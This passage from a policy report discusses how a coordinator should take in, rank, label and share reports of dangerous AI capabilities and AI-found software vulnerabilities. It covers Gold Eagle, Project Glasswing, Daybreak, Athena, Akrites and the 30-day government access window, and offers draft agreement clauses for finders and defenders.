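The coordinator should also avoid collecting more than it needs. O’Brien and colleagues recommend that it take only the minimum necessary to sort reports, and that it classify incoming and outgoing information by sensitivity. In the Larkspur example, the company could keep the prompts and tool setup on its own systems until someone needed them:

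> The Coordinator shall staff a contact point at all hours, maintain a separate backup route for reports, and accept encrypted and anonymous reports. It shall ask only for the information it needs to rank and route a report, and shall leave prompts, designs and tool setups with the Finder until a named recipient needs them.

The coordinator then validates the report. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* starts with collection and a check for duplicates, then moves to analysis and mitigation. For ordinary software, an analyst can often install the product and try the attack. The coordinator usually has no copy of an unreleased AI model, so it has to examine the test records, question the finder or ask government testers with access to repeat the result. It also needs staff who can tell what an evaluation measured, because a biological result that a developer files under cybersecurity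 would otherwise go to the wrong agency.

The amount of proof a coordinator demands should depend on what the recipient has to do. Jay Gazlay, who runs vulnerability management at CISA, said in October that he needs "to see proof" before telling anyone to act, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. That standard is reasonable for an order to shut down a hospital's network and install a patch, but too strict for a message asking a utility to check which controllers it owns. The coordinator should therefore send a plausible report on time, marked "unverified", and follow up when it knows more.

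Duplicate reports also need different treatment for AI capabilities than for software vulnerabilities. Merging two reports of the same browser vulnerability saves work, but when a second developer independently reports the same dangerous capability, it means that secrecy about the first model will not protect anyone for long. Software that automatically discards repeats would hide this from the people ranking the reports.

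### Ranking reports by urgency

CERT/CC and CISA rank software vulnerabilities with Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which produces a decision instead of a numerical score, as K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes. An analyst answers a short series of questions, and each combination of answers leads to a recommended action.

In CISA's version, the decision depends on whether attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and how much damage it could do to essential services and public well-being. The four possible decisions are track, track more closely, attend and act. A flaw that criminals are using against hospitals might be rated "act", which means fixing it as soon as possible. The same flaw in an office's internal booking system might only be worth tracking.

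"Stakeholder-specific" means people with different jobs use different questions. A coordinator considers whether the report is credible and already public, how many suppliers the flaw affects, whether they are responding, how useful the flaw is to an attacker and whether it threatens public safety. The coordinator then decides whether to decline, track or coordinate the case.

This answers part of an objection from Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and handling. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she argues that a central body cannot give a hospital, a bank and a federal agency the same patching order and be right for all three. She is correct, but a coordinator can rank warnings by how quickly to pass them on and leave each defender to decide what to fix first.

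O'Brien and colleagues want a version of SSVC for dual-use capabilities. They suggest that the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead the work, or else Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), of which CERT/CC is part, or the Frontier Model Forum. Most of the existing questions would have to change. There may be no supplier to contact, and by the time anyone has evidence of exploitation the early warning has failed. A first attempt might use these questions:

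| Question | Range of answers | Larkspur's report |
|---|---|---|
| How strong is the evidence? | From an untested claim to success against a real system | Success in a simulation, 4 times in 20 |
| Who can use the capability now? | From the developer only to anyone | Larkspur only |
| What would an attacker need? | From an expert team to a novice with a laptop | Common tools and about $300 an attempt |
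| How bad could the harm be? | From local and temporary to mass casualties | Serious: loss of control over a water plant |
| What can defenders do with the warning? | From nothing yet to a complete fix | Start checking controllers |

The answers would lead to one of four decisions: *record* the report, *watch* for changes and retest, *convene* the defenders within 36 hours, or declare an *emergency* and phone them immediately. Larkspur's report belongs under "convene". If someone then stole the model's weights, the second answer would change and the case would become an emergency, even though the model had not changed.

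The answer to the last question should affect who receives the report more than how soon they receive it. A capability that nobody can yet defend against should not drop to the bottom of the list, because the developer can still restrict access and researchers can start looking for a defence.

Any set of questions will still leave some decisions to staff judgement. O'Brien and colleagues expect staff to judge, for example, when to alert the National Security Council, because the science of testing AI models is still immature. The coordinator could check how consistent these judgements are by having two analysts separately rank the same 20 past or invented cases. Any question on which they often disagreed would need clearer wording.

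Ranking also has to take into account how much defenders can handle at once. In November 2026, Wall Street executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found vulnerabilities had temporarily overwhelmed systems, according to press reports collected in ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026). If a utility already has five urgent warnings, the coordinator should tell it which one can wait.

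### Choosing recipients and marking the report

The agreement should list defenders by type of danger in an annex, so that staff already know whom to call about a pathogen, for example. The coordinator would normally tell the lead agency for that danger first, then the companies that can reduce it. Other AI developers may also need to check whether their own models can do the same thing. They can usually do this with a description of the test, without learning how the finder's model performed or how the finder's staff elicited the result.

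The coordinator then has to mark how widely recipients may share each message. Cybersecurity teams do this with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains the protocol, and its current version has five labels. The last column applies them to Larkspur's finding.

| Label | Who may see the message | What the coordinator might send |
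|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it | The full notice, to named staff at CISA |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | The controller's model number and weak points, to utilities that use it |
| Amber | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need it | Instructions for checking the controller, to firms that maintain it for utilities |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | General advice on protecting controllers, to the whole water sector |
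| Clear | Anyone | A public summary after the embargo |

For example, WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) is labelled "clear" because it only summarises public news for water utilities.

A label is quick to read, and cybersecurity staff already know the system. But it limits only who may see a message. It does not restrict what recipients do with the message, require them to encrypt it or create a legal duty by itself. The term "community" is also vague, so the agreement has to define it for each subject, as well as make the labels binding.

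The finder's consent is another possible obstacle. The skeleton agreement requires it for onward sharing unless a listed exception applies, and a finder that is asleep or talking to its lawyers could hold up an urgent warning. A narrow exception would solve this:

> The Coordinator shall label every message it sends, and recipients shall not share a message beyond what its label allows. The Coordinator may send a shorter message with a less restrictive label if the Finder has approved the text or has not objected within 12 hours. In an emergency, the Coordinator may warn anyone who can reduce the danger, and shall tell the Finder within 4 hours what it sent and to whom.

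### Feedback and deletion

Finders are more likely to report again if they know their first report led to something. The coordinator should tell them how it ranked the report, why, and what defenders decided to do. It may have to withhold some recipients' names, since a list of those who received Larkspur's warning would reveal which utilities have a vulnerable controller. In that case, it can give the number and type of recipients.

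Deletion is harder for capability reports than for software vulnerabilities, because there is often no patch that makes the details harmless. The coordinator should therefore reconsider what it stores every time it renews an embargo, without waiting for the case to close. US agencies also have to keep some records by law, so the clause cannot promise complete deletion:

> Within 30 days of closing a case, the Coordinator shall delete the report, ask every recipient to do the same, and confirm this to the Finder. It may keep the case number, the dates, the type of danger and the hash of the report. If the law requires it to keep more, it shall store those records offline and tell the Finder what they are.

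The short record lets staff recognise a later report of the same capability without keeping instructions that a thief could use.

### Where to house the coordinator

O'Brien and colleagues judge possible hosts by technical expertise, connections, impartiality and security. In 2024 they found no obvious host. Their shortlist included the Bureau of Industry and Security, CISA, an office in the Department of Energy, and the AI Safety Institute, which is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They thought a body outside government was possible but preferred one inside it. The table compares the main types of host.

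| Host | Expertise | Connections | Impartiality | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, such as the Bureau of Industry and Security | AI chips and export controls | Has received developers' reports; poorly placed to share them widely | Finders may fear that it will use reports against them | Government systems |
| Non-regulatory agency, such as CAISI | Testing AI models | Strong with developers, weaker with utilities and hospitals | No power to punish, but answers to the administration | Government systems, with access to classified work |
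| University research centre, such as SEI | Software vulnerabilities; much less on biology | Decades of work with researchers and vendors | Strict rules on conflicts of interest; a military sponsor | Used to holding companies' sensitive data |
| Industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Advanced AI models | Strong among its members | Belongs to the companies it would receive reports about | Members control it; limited access to classified material |
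| Sector sharing centre, such as WaterISAC | The sector's own systems | Strong with operators, weak with AI developers | Serves its members | Varies widely |

CISA falls between the first two types. It has long worked with private defenders, and the Department of Homeland Security can hold some advisory meetings in private, which would help working groups discuss sensitive reports. But CISA has been preparing a regulation on reporting cyber incidents, so a company might hesitate to tell it too much. The Department of Energy has classified test facilities and close links with nuclear security staff, which makes it a natural specialist for nuclear findings.

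SEI is a federally funded research and development center, which means it works for the government but stays outside it. K&L Gates explains that such centres must be objective and free of conflicts of interest, and generally may not compete with private companies. These rules are meant to let companies share secrets with the centres. But the centres also owe their government sponsor full disclosure of their affairs, and SEI's sponsor is the Department of War (the Pentagon). A finder would want to know whether that disclosure includes the finder's report.

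No single host does well on all four criteria, so it is probably most practical to divide the work by subject. CAISI could receive capability reports because it already tests unreleased models and cannot fine anyone, although Congress would need to give it a permanent basis in law. CERT/CC could continue to handle software vulnerabilities and take on model flaws. Sector sharing centres could pass warnings to the operators they know. Finders should still have a single address for reports, since many of them do not know whom to tell. O'Brien and colleagues similarly want central reporting but would leave the defence to agencies that know each sector.

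#### The planned AI sharing centre

The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security. It would be the first such centre for a technology instead of a sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and would help AI companies exchange information about threats and brief the government.

The AI information-sharing center was still only a plan in February 2026. That month, Nick Andersen of CISA told reporters that a draft memo was going through government and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials were still discussing how to divide leadership between government and industry, and how to avoid duplicating what companies already had. Andersen also hoped to prevent the industry from forming a separate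 group later, but the Frontier Model Forum's members had already signed their sharing agreement almost a year earlier.

The proposed AI-ISAC would cover security threats, including AI-written malware and vulnerabilities in models. It would be well suited to handling reports of model flaws, but unless the final plan is broader, a developer whose model can help design a biological virus would have little reason to contact it.

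#### The fusion-centre proposal

Hersman addresses that omission in her July 2026 case for an AI threat fusion centre, which would combine what companies and the government know. Cyberattacks are common, and organisations have established ways to share at least unclassified information about them, but she finds no equivalent channel between government and industry for biological misuse, which is rare. She thinks one will be needed soon, citing a 2025 benchmark on which advanced models outperformed 94% of expert virologists. She acknowledges that the benchmark measures knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

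Her other concern is that information about how hostile groups try to obtain and use such capabilities remains highly classified. This matters for ranking because a developer may know that its model can improve a toxin but not whether anyone is looking for that toxin. An analyst with access to intelligence can take both into account.

The analyst then has the difficult task of warning a DNA synthesis company without revealing the intelligence. Some company staff would need security clearances, and everyone else would need a short unclassified warning with instructions. A biological channel could start with a few developers, the largest DNA synthesis companies and the Department of Health and Human Services, without waiting for a centre that covers every danger.

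### Gold Eagle, the main live test

Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, is the closest thing to a working coordinator for AI findings. The White House's June order required the Treasury to form it within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse has to find and confirm vulnerabilities, help get patches to users in order of priority, and coordinate scanning so that participants don't all search the same software. The White House announced on 14 July that Gold Eagle had begun taking in reports.

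The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, with CISA and the Department of War in supporting roles, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that, at launch, the administration had not named an agency to make daily decisions. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director who presented the project to the press, was one of its main advocates. He was reportedly fired in November, and the administration chose the Pentagon's Kirsten Davies to replace him, according to ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026).

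#### How reports reach CERT/CC

SEI, which built the intake platform, calls it VINCE (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment), and CERT/CC has used it since 2020. CyberScoop and The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* call it VINTS, which appears to be a mistake, and CyberScoop describes the platform as new.

Its role is also in dispute. K&L Gates describes Gold Eagle as a separate platform that collects reports and forwards some of them to VINCE. SEI's Paul Ruggiero told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE itself will take in the reports, use automation and AI to analyse and rank them, and deliver them to CERT/CC for possible coordinated disclosure. CISA's August fact sheet is mostly compatible with SEI's account. According to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), Gold Eagle is an addition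 to VINCE that screens reports and removes duplicates, and those that qualify become cases in VINCE.

The route became more complicated in September, when CISA launched VINCE-NT, a platform it hosts and manages itself, according to SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026). CERT/CC still accepts reports through the older VINCE, but since 17 November anyone who wants CISA to act has had to use VINCE-NT. It is unclear how Gold Eagle connects to the new platform. An agreement should therefore keep the reporting address in an annex, where the coordinator can change it in a day.

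#### What it covers and what participants get

Gold Eagle handles software vulnerabilities. Larkspur could report the two vulnerabilities in the water controller, but none of the tasks the order gives Gold Eagle covers the model's ability to find and exploit them. Some model flaws can reach CERT/CC another way. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, SEI is connecting the FLARE-AI reporting tool to VINCE. CERT/CC can then give a flaw a standard identification number and publish a notice for every company whose product contains it.

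Anyone can submit a vulnerability through VINCE, but wider participation requires an application. WaterISAC participates on behalf of water utilities, and in July it told members they could apply by email to join directly.

The terms are still largely unknown. As of 29 July, the administration had published no guidance on confidentiality, the use of submitted information or how it would set priorities, according to K&L Gates. In September, the law firm Wiley Rein suggested in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that a contract for participants might have to supply some of the protections. The order itself creates no enforceable rights against the government, and the 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information protects only submissions that meet its conditions. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’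 to Cyber Defense* that the lack of clear protection could make companies hesitate, especially over vulnerabilities with no fix. Gold Eagle therefore asks companies to trust it as much as they would the coordinator in the skeleton agreement, but without published promises on use, onward sharing or deletion.

### What a coordinator costs

The 2024 estimate of 15 staff and about $8 million a year is about $80,000 per report if the office receives 100 reports a year, or $8,000 if it receives 1,000. O'Brien and colleagues based the estimate on CISA's budget for managing vulnerabilities, and it covers salaries, technology, training and outreach. If each employee works 1,800 hours a year, the office has 27,000 hours, which allows 270 hours per report for 100 reports or 27 for 1,000. That seems reasonable for findings that may require several experts and a secure meeting.

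AI-found software vulnerabilities arrive in much larger numbers. Anthropic alone had reported 5,087 to open-source projects by early November, five times the office's annual maximum. CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, had gained more than 67,000 entries by 18 September 2026 and may reach about 96,000 by the end of the year, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026). Handling 96,000 at $8,000 each would cost $768 million. In October, Gazlay said that Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, but MeriTalk's account doesn't give the number Gold Eagle had already handled.

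An office with 15 staff and 200,000 cases would have about eight minutes and $40 for each one. If software correctly dismissed or merged 95% of them, staff would have 2.7 hours for each of the remaining 10,000. For staff to have 27 hours per remaining case, the software would have to correctly dismiss or merge 99.5%.

These figures show that a capability office and a vulnerability clearinghouse are different kinds of operation. The clearinghouse depends on automation, while the capability office depends on a few specialists with time to think. Putting both in one queue would be a mistake, because a rare report of a biological capability could wait behind thousands of minor bugs. The figures do not show what Gold Eagle needs, since most vulnerabilities go straight to the software's maker and many require only a short message.

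### The critics and the replies

Moussouris doubts that CERT/CC has enough analysts for Gold Eagle, and told Cybersecurity Dive that reports could wait weeks or months without more funding. SEI's answer is automation. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, lends this some support, noting that organisations have become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. But after a flaw is confirmed, someone still has to find the right maintainer, agree on a date and help with the fix. Moussouris argues that these steps, not discovery, have always been the bottleneck.

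Another complaint is that Gold Eagle has little power. Participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything or stop outside researchers from scanning the same software as its members. Lorenc expects most people to keep reporting to software makers first. He sees the clearinghouse as somewhere to go when a vulnerability needs national coordination, a useful role but a more modest one than the White House described. CISA likewise says Gold Eagle supplements private efforts.

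CERT/CC has also managed without such powers for decades, partly because vendors know it will publish after 45 days. A coordinator for capabilities cannot rely on that threat, so it depends much more on promises in the agreement, such as the pause before release and the defenders' duty to respond.

Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, goes further and sees no need for the government to step in. He argues that private companies are coordinating well and that Congress had already given the public role to CISA, which the administration should restaff. Three private schemes started at about the same time as Gold Eagle: Akrites at the Linux Foundation, Chainguard's Athena, and Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat. The best reply to Stamos is that the government knows more about which systems hostile states are targeting and can reach the people who operate them. That supports having a federal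 coordinator, but not putting the Treasury in charge. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which explains the choice of the Treasury, but Moussouris points out that researchers and vendors have built trust with CERT/CC and CISA.

The most serious security objection is that a single database of unpatched vulnerabilities would be extremely valuable to a spy agency or criminal group. Moussouris asks why anyone would attack a thousand companies when one break-in could yield all their bugs. Officials told The Record in July that they were still building a way to distribute vulnerabilities without leaks. CERT/CC has held sensitive reports since 1988, but never so many.

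Government hosts have had recent security failures. According to Luta Security, access keys belonging to CISA sat in a public code repository for six months. The Post Millennial's *Treasury Dept.'s financial crimes unit hit in ‘cybersecurity incident’* reported that intruders entered some systems at the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) in November. There was no evidence that they had reached its main database of banks' reports. FinCEN is one of the federal clearinghouses that O'Brien and colleagues cite as precedents for their coordinator.

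Splitting the database would reduce the damage from a break-in. The coordinator could store biological, nuclear and cyber reports separately, give each analyst access only to assigned cases, and leave the most dangerous details with the finder. These measures would slow the work, since an analyst may have to request a file during an emergency.

FinCEN also took some systems offline as a precaution, and excused institutions that could not file their reports. A bank can file a week late without much harm, but a warning about an attack on water plants cannot wait for the coordinator to repair its servers. The intake clause therefore requires a second route for reports. This route should run on separate systems, and the parties should test it at least twice a year.

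## What defenders promise in return for early warning

Once the coordinator forwards a warning, the finder can no longer control what happens to it. In the Larkspur example, an engineer at a utility could mention it to a supplier, a rival AI company could learn that such a model is possible, or an intelligence agency could keep the controller's weakness secret to use in its own operations. A finder that expects any of this will report late or not at all, so defenders have to make their promises before they receive a warning.

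| Defender's duty | Why the finder needs it | How the coordinator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Use the warning only for defence | A rival could copy the capability, or an agency could attack with it | Audit who opened the report and for what stated purpose |
| Limit who sees it | Every extra reader is another possible leak | Compare the access log with the approved names; word each copy slightly differently, so that a leaked copy points to its source |
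| Keep the embargo | Early publicity helps attackers before defenders are ready | Watch for public mentions and compare their dates |
| Act by a set date | Otherwise the finder took a risk for nothing | Ask for a completion date, then scan or retest the system |
| Report back | The finder needs to know when it can safely publish or release its model | Compare the defender's account with the scan |
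| Report leaks | The finder may need to restrict its model within hours | Compare reported leaks with those that come to light in other ways |

A scan can show whether a utility has updated its controllers, but logs can't track what an engineer does with an idea after reading about it. When a duty is hard to check, it is safer to share less information, such as only which controller to inspect, so that the utility has little to misuse.

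### Deadlines and leaks

An agreement that sets a deadline for defenders to act must also let them refuse. A small utility may have nobody who can reprogram a controller, and the coordinator needs to know this while there is still time to find someone else.

> The Defender shall tell the Coordinator whether it will act, needs more information or cannot act within 2 working days of receiving a warning, or within 12 hours in an emergency. If it will act, it shall name a responsible person and a completion date. It shall report progress at least every 25 days. Within 5 days of finishing, it shall report what it changed and what remains exposed.

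The 25-day interval gives the coordinator time to include the news in its own 30-day update to the finder. Athena, an open-source security coalition, already uses such replies. According to Chainguard's *Expanding Athena*, each security company that joins describes the software it cares about, the types of vulnerability it can block and the notice it needs. The company then accepts or declines each vulnerability it receives, and Athena uses the answers to improve later choices.

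The embargo also needs careful wording, because defensive work is often visible. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Embargo Policy*, a model policy for open-source projects, bars recipients from even hinting at what they know. Applied strictly, that could stop a utility from replacing 200 controllers, since the supplier would wonder why. The agreement should allow defenders to take any protective step and ask only that they not explain why they are taking it.

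Defenders also have to accept the embargo before they see the details. CERT/CC's *Working With Others* advises starting with a small group, because embargoes are harder to negotiate in a large one. If participants propose different end dates, it recommends accepting the earliest and treating the later ones as requests for an extension.

The same CNCF policy requires anyone who shares too much by accident to report exactly what leaked and to whom. The project then reviews what went wrong. An AI agreement could add a deadline and a reason to be honest:

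> A party that learns of a leak shall tell the Coordinator within 4 hours what leaked, to whom and when, even if it does not yet know the cause. The Coordinator shall not expel a party for an accidental leak that it reports on time. It may expel a party that conceals one.

A defender that expects to be expelled for a leak has a strong reason to hide it during the hours when the developer can still respond, though some finders will think a more lenient policy too forgiving.

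### Project Glasswing

In 2026, Anthropic went beyond warning selected defenders. It gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with the dangerous capability, and asked them to use it on their own systems. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the scheme on 7 April with 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

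Anthropic expected partners to search for vulnerabilities, test their own defences and share lessons "to the extent they're able". It promised to report publicly within 90 days. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that the partners asked for confidentiality terms because they worried that attackers would target them. Anthropic relaxed those terms in May. Partners may now share findings with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, maintainers, the media and the public, as long as they follow responsible-disclosure norms.

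Confidentiality terms that reassured the first 50 participants also made it harder for them to tell anyone else about a shared weakness. Drafters should therefore include permission to warn others in the first version of the agreement.

A second group of about 150 organisations joined in June. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they are based in more than 15 countries, and many work in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before it got access.

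#### The published access terms

Since 6 October, existing Glasswing members have been moving into the top tier of a broader scheme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | 2 days |
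| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | 2 weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for the top tier. The two higher tiers require background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic. Participants may work only on their own organisation's systems unless Anthropic separately approves work for customers. Anthropic normally keeps their data to check for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

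These terms cover permitted use and security in more detail than the duties above, which makes sense when the recipient gets a tool that can be used for attacks. They are meant to prevent misuse rather than to make sure participants fix what they find.

#### What defenders found and fixed

The 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The update doesn't give the total number of vulnerabilities the partners had fixed.

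Better figures exist for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. By late May it had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity bugs, and maintainers had patched 75, or 14%. Some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. As of 2 November, Anthropic had reported bugs of all severities to 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, about 71%, but the patched share was only 12%. The two percentages for patching cover different mixes of bugs, so they do not show that patching got worse, but a backlog remained more than five months later.

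Some reports are delayed before they reach maintainers. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest are duplicates or bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, and Anthropic attributes many of the other delays to limited capacity. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 findings that the firms had not checked.

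Anthropic deserves some credit for correcting its counts. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three November totals were lower than October's because the company had found duplicates among its own reports and stopped counting them. But "patched" means only that a project has released a fix, which hospitals or banks may not have installed.

Defenders with their own code and paid staff did much better. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes this partly to companies repairing their own software. Early access therefore helps most when the recipient can make the fix. When the recipient can't, a deadline in an agreement will not produce a patch, and the coordinator should send money, engineers or a finished repair along with the warning.

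### Daybreak

OpenAI took a similar approach. Daybreak first offered three levels of access, from the standard GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5-Cyber, which CyberScoop described as a preview for specialised work under controlled conditions. OpenAI has since introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. It recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Individuals, companies and governments can apply for Blue.

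The main condition is that the work must be defensive and authorised. In June, OpenAI's terms limited the work to systems, networks and data that users own, operate or have explicit permission to test. This is easier to apply than a general promise of good intentions because an auditor can ask to see the permission.

OpenAI has also tried to reach organisations that would never apply for access to a model. In August, it expanded a programme that puts its models into security companies' products (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). In September, it committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, to be used over six months, with priority for defenders short of resources (Mboizi, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands*, 2026). The number of weaknesses that defenders repair with this help would be a better guide to its value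 than the amount OpenAI is offering.

### Akrites and Athena

Two other schemes are trying to raise the low patching rate for open-source software. One of them, Athena, started on 16 June with founding members including Cisco, Cloudflare, Docker and JPMorganChase, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainguard, JPMorgan, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats*. Members submit vulnerabilities through an encrypted portal. Athena removes duplicates and builds fixes under embargo, while security companies block attacks on those flaws in their customers' networks.

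At launch, the coalition had produced 2,000 patches across 500 projects, according to Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches*. Three weeks later, Chainguard reported that Athena had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities, 42% of them critical or high severity. There are no newer public totals. Processing a vulnerability falls well short of fixing it, and the first coordinated wave of fixes to the original projects was still to come. Chainguard estimated that even well-run disclosure might reach at most half of the projects, because many maintainers are unreachable or exhausted.

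Athena passes finished fixes to Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched on 25 June with members including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Akrites gives maintainers one confidential response team to deal with, instead of many companies reporting the same bug. If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will look after it and release the fix itself. Akrites has not yet published any results.

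Pat Opet, JPMorganChase's security chief, wants Akrites to measure success by how many systems have installed a patch. An agreement should use the same measure, because a published patch doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it. The clause above therefore includes a question for defenders about what remains exposed.

### Thirty days for the government

Under Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, the federal government can get access to some AI models before other defenders do. The order calls for a classified benchmark of models' cyber skills. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release a covered model to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners.

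The access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and non-disclosure. Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access will misuse or steal the model. These requirements cover most of what a finder would ask of any defender, but the order leaves the details to a voluntary framework.

The administration finished that framework by its August deadline, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. CBS News confirmed in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that the framework was finished, but did not obtain details of its contents. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

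Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30 days, only a few government employees may use a model, and agencies must store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs. These protections are sensible, and a finder could ask for them in an information-sharing agreement.

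The framework excludes open models and states that it does not restrict them after release. This leaves a gap in early warning, since the last weeks before an open model's release are the best time to prepare. An information-sharing agreement could cover those weeks by requiring developers of open models to report on the same triggers as other developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies two other possible gaps: developers can decline to take part, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

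Only participating companies receive the framework's details, so researchers and US allies have to guess at them, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the secrecy favours large companies and notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. According to Nolan, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy non-profit, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies can read it. The test questions have to stay secret because developers could otherwise train models to do well on them, but there is no comparable reason to hide who may see a model, how agencies may use it or how they choose partners.

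The 30 days also create a timing problem for an information-sharing agreement. If testers find on the second day that a model can take over water plants, utilities should not have to wait four weeks because they are "other" partners. They need a warning, not the model:

> A period of government access to a model does not delay any warning that this agreement requires.

### Who counts as a defender

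Garg, Chernow and colleagues, writing for Aspen Digital, argue that AI developers should not decide alone who gets early access. No company knows all the equipment that different industries use, so private selection will miss some of them. Organisations left out cannot tell whether the reason was risk or relationships. Their alternative, "Responsible Advanced Access", would have public answers to five questions:

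- **Eligibility:** who qualifies, based on the damage that an attack on them would cause or their special ability to find weaknesses, and how to apply.
- **Duties:** how participants must handle the model, test with it and share lessons.
- **Sequence:** who gets access first, and how it expands as defenders become able to deal with the findings.
- **Coordination:** which existing body brings developers, agencies and industries together.
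- **Rules:** what counts as misuse, who enforces the terms and what happens to violators.

The proposal comes from employees of Comcast, a large communications company that would probably qualify under these criteria. Their argument for publishing the criteria is still good, and Anthropic's October terms already answer several of the questions. But the proposal is vague about how to rank organisations that all qualify, which is the hardest question.

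Anthropic's estimate of 100 million people is one answer, and it favours companies with widely used software. Favouring them is usually efficient because one repair by a vendor can protect thousands of hospitals. It works less well for problems that each hospital must fix itself, such as a badly configured network.

A small hospital probably has little use for direct access to a hacking model. Anthropic's lowest tier requires multi-factor authentication, which must be phishing-resistant from 15 December. A hospital with one IT employee may struggle to meet that requirement, and struggle more to handle the hundreds of findings that could follow. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) offers a better route, in which security products run the model in the background and give users only a patch or an alert. This is also safer, since users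 cannot ask the model for an exploit. The executive order directs agencies to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Access is less certain for foreign operators. *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency received access to Mythos. But the US government helps review applicants for Anthropic's top tier, and in June it used an export control directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5. A European grid operator that relied on the model could lose it because of a dispute in Washington. Warnings should therefore not depend on access to a model, and the agreement could let a foreign operator receive them through its national response team.

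Volunteer maintainers can apply to Anthropic for access as individuals if they verify their identity with an official photo ID. Access matters less to most of them than getting fewer duplicate reports and more finished repairs, which Akrites promises.

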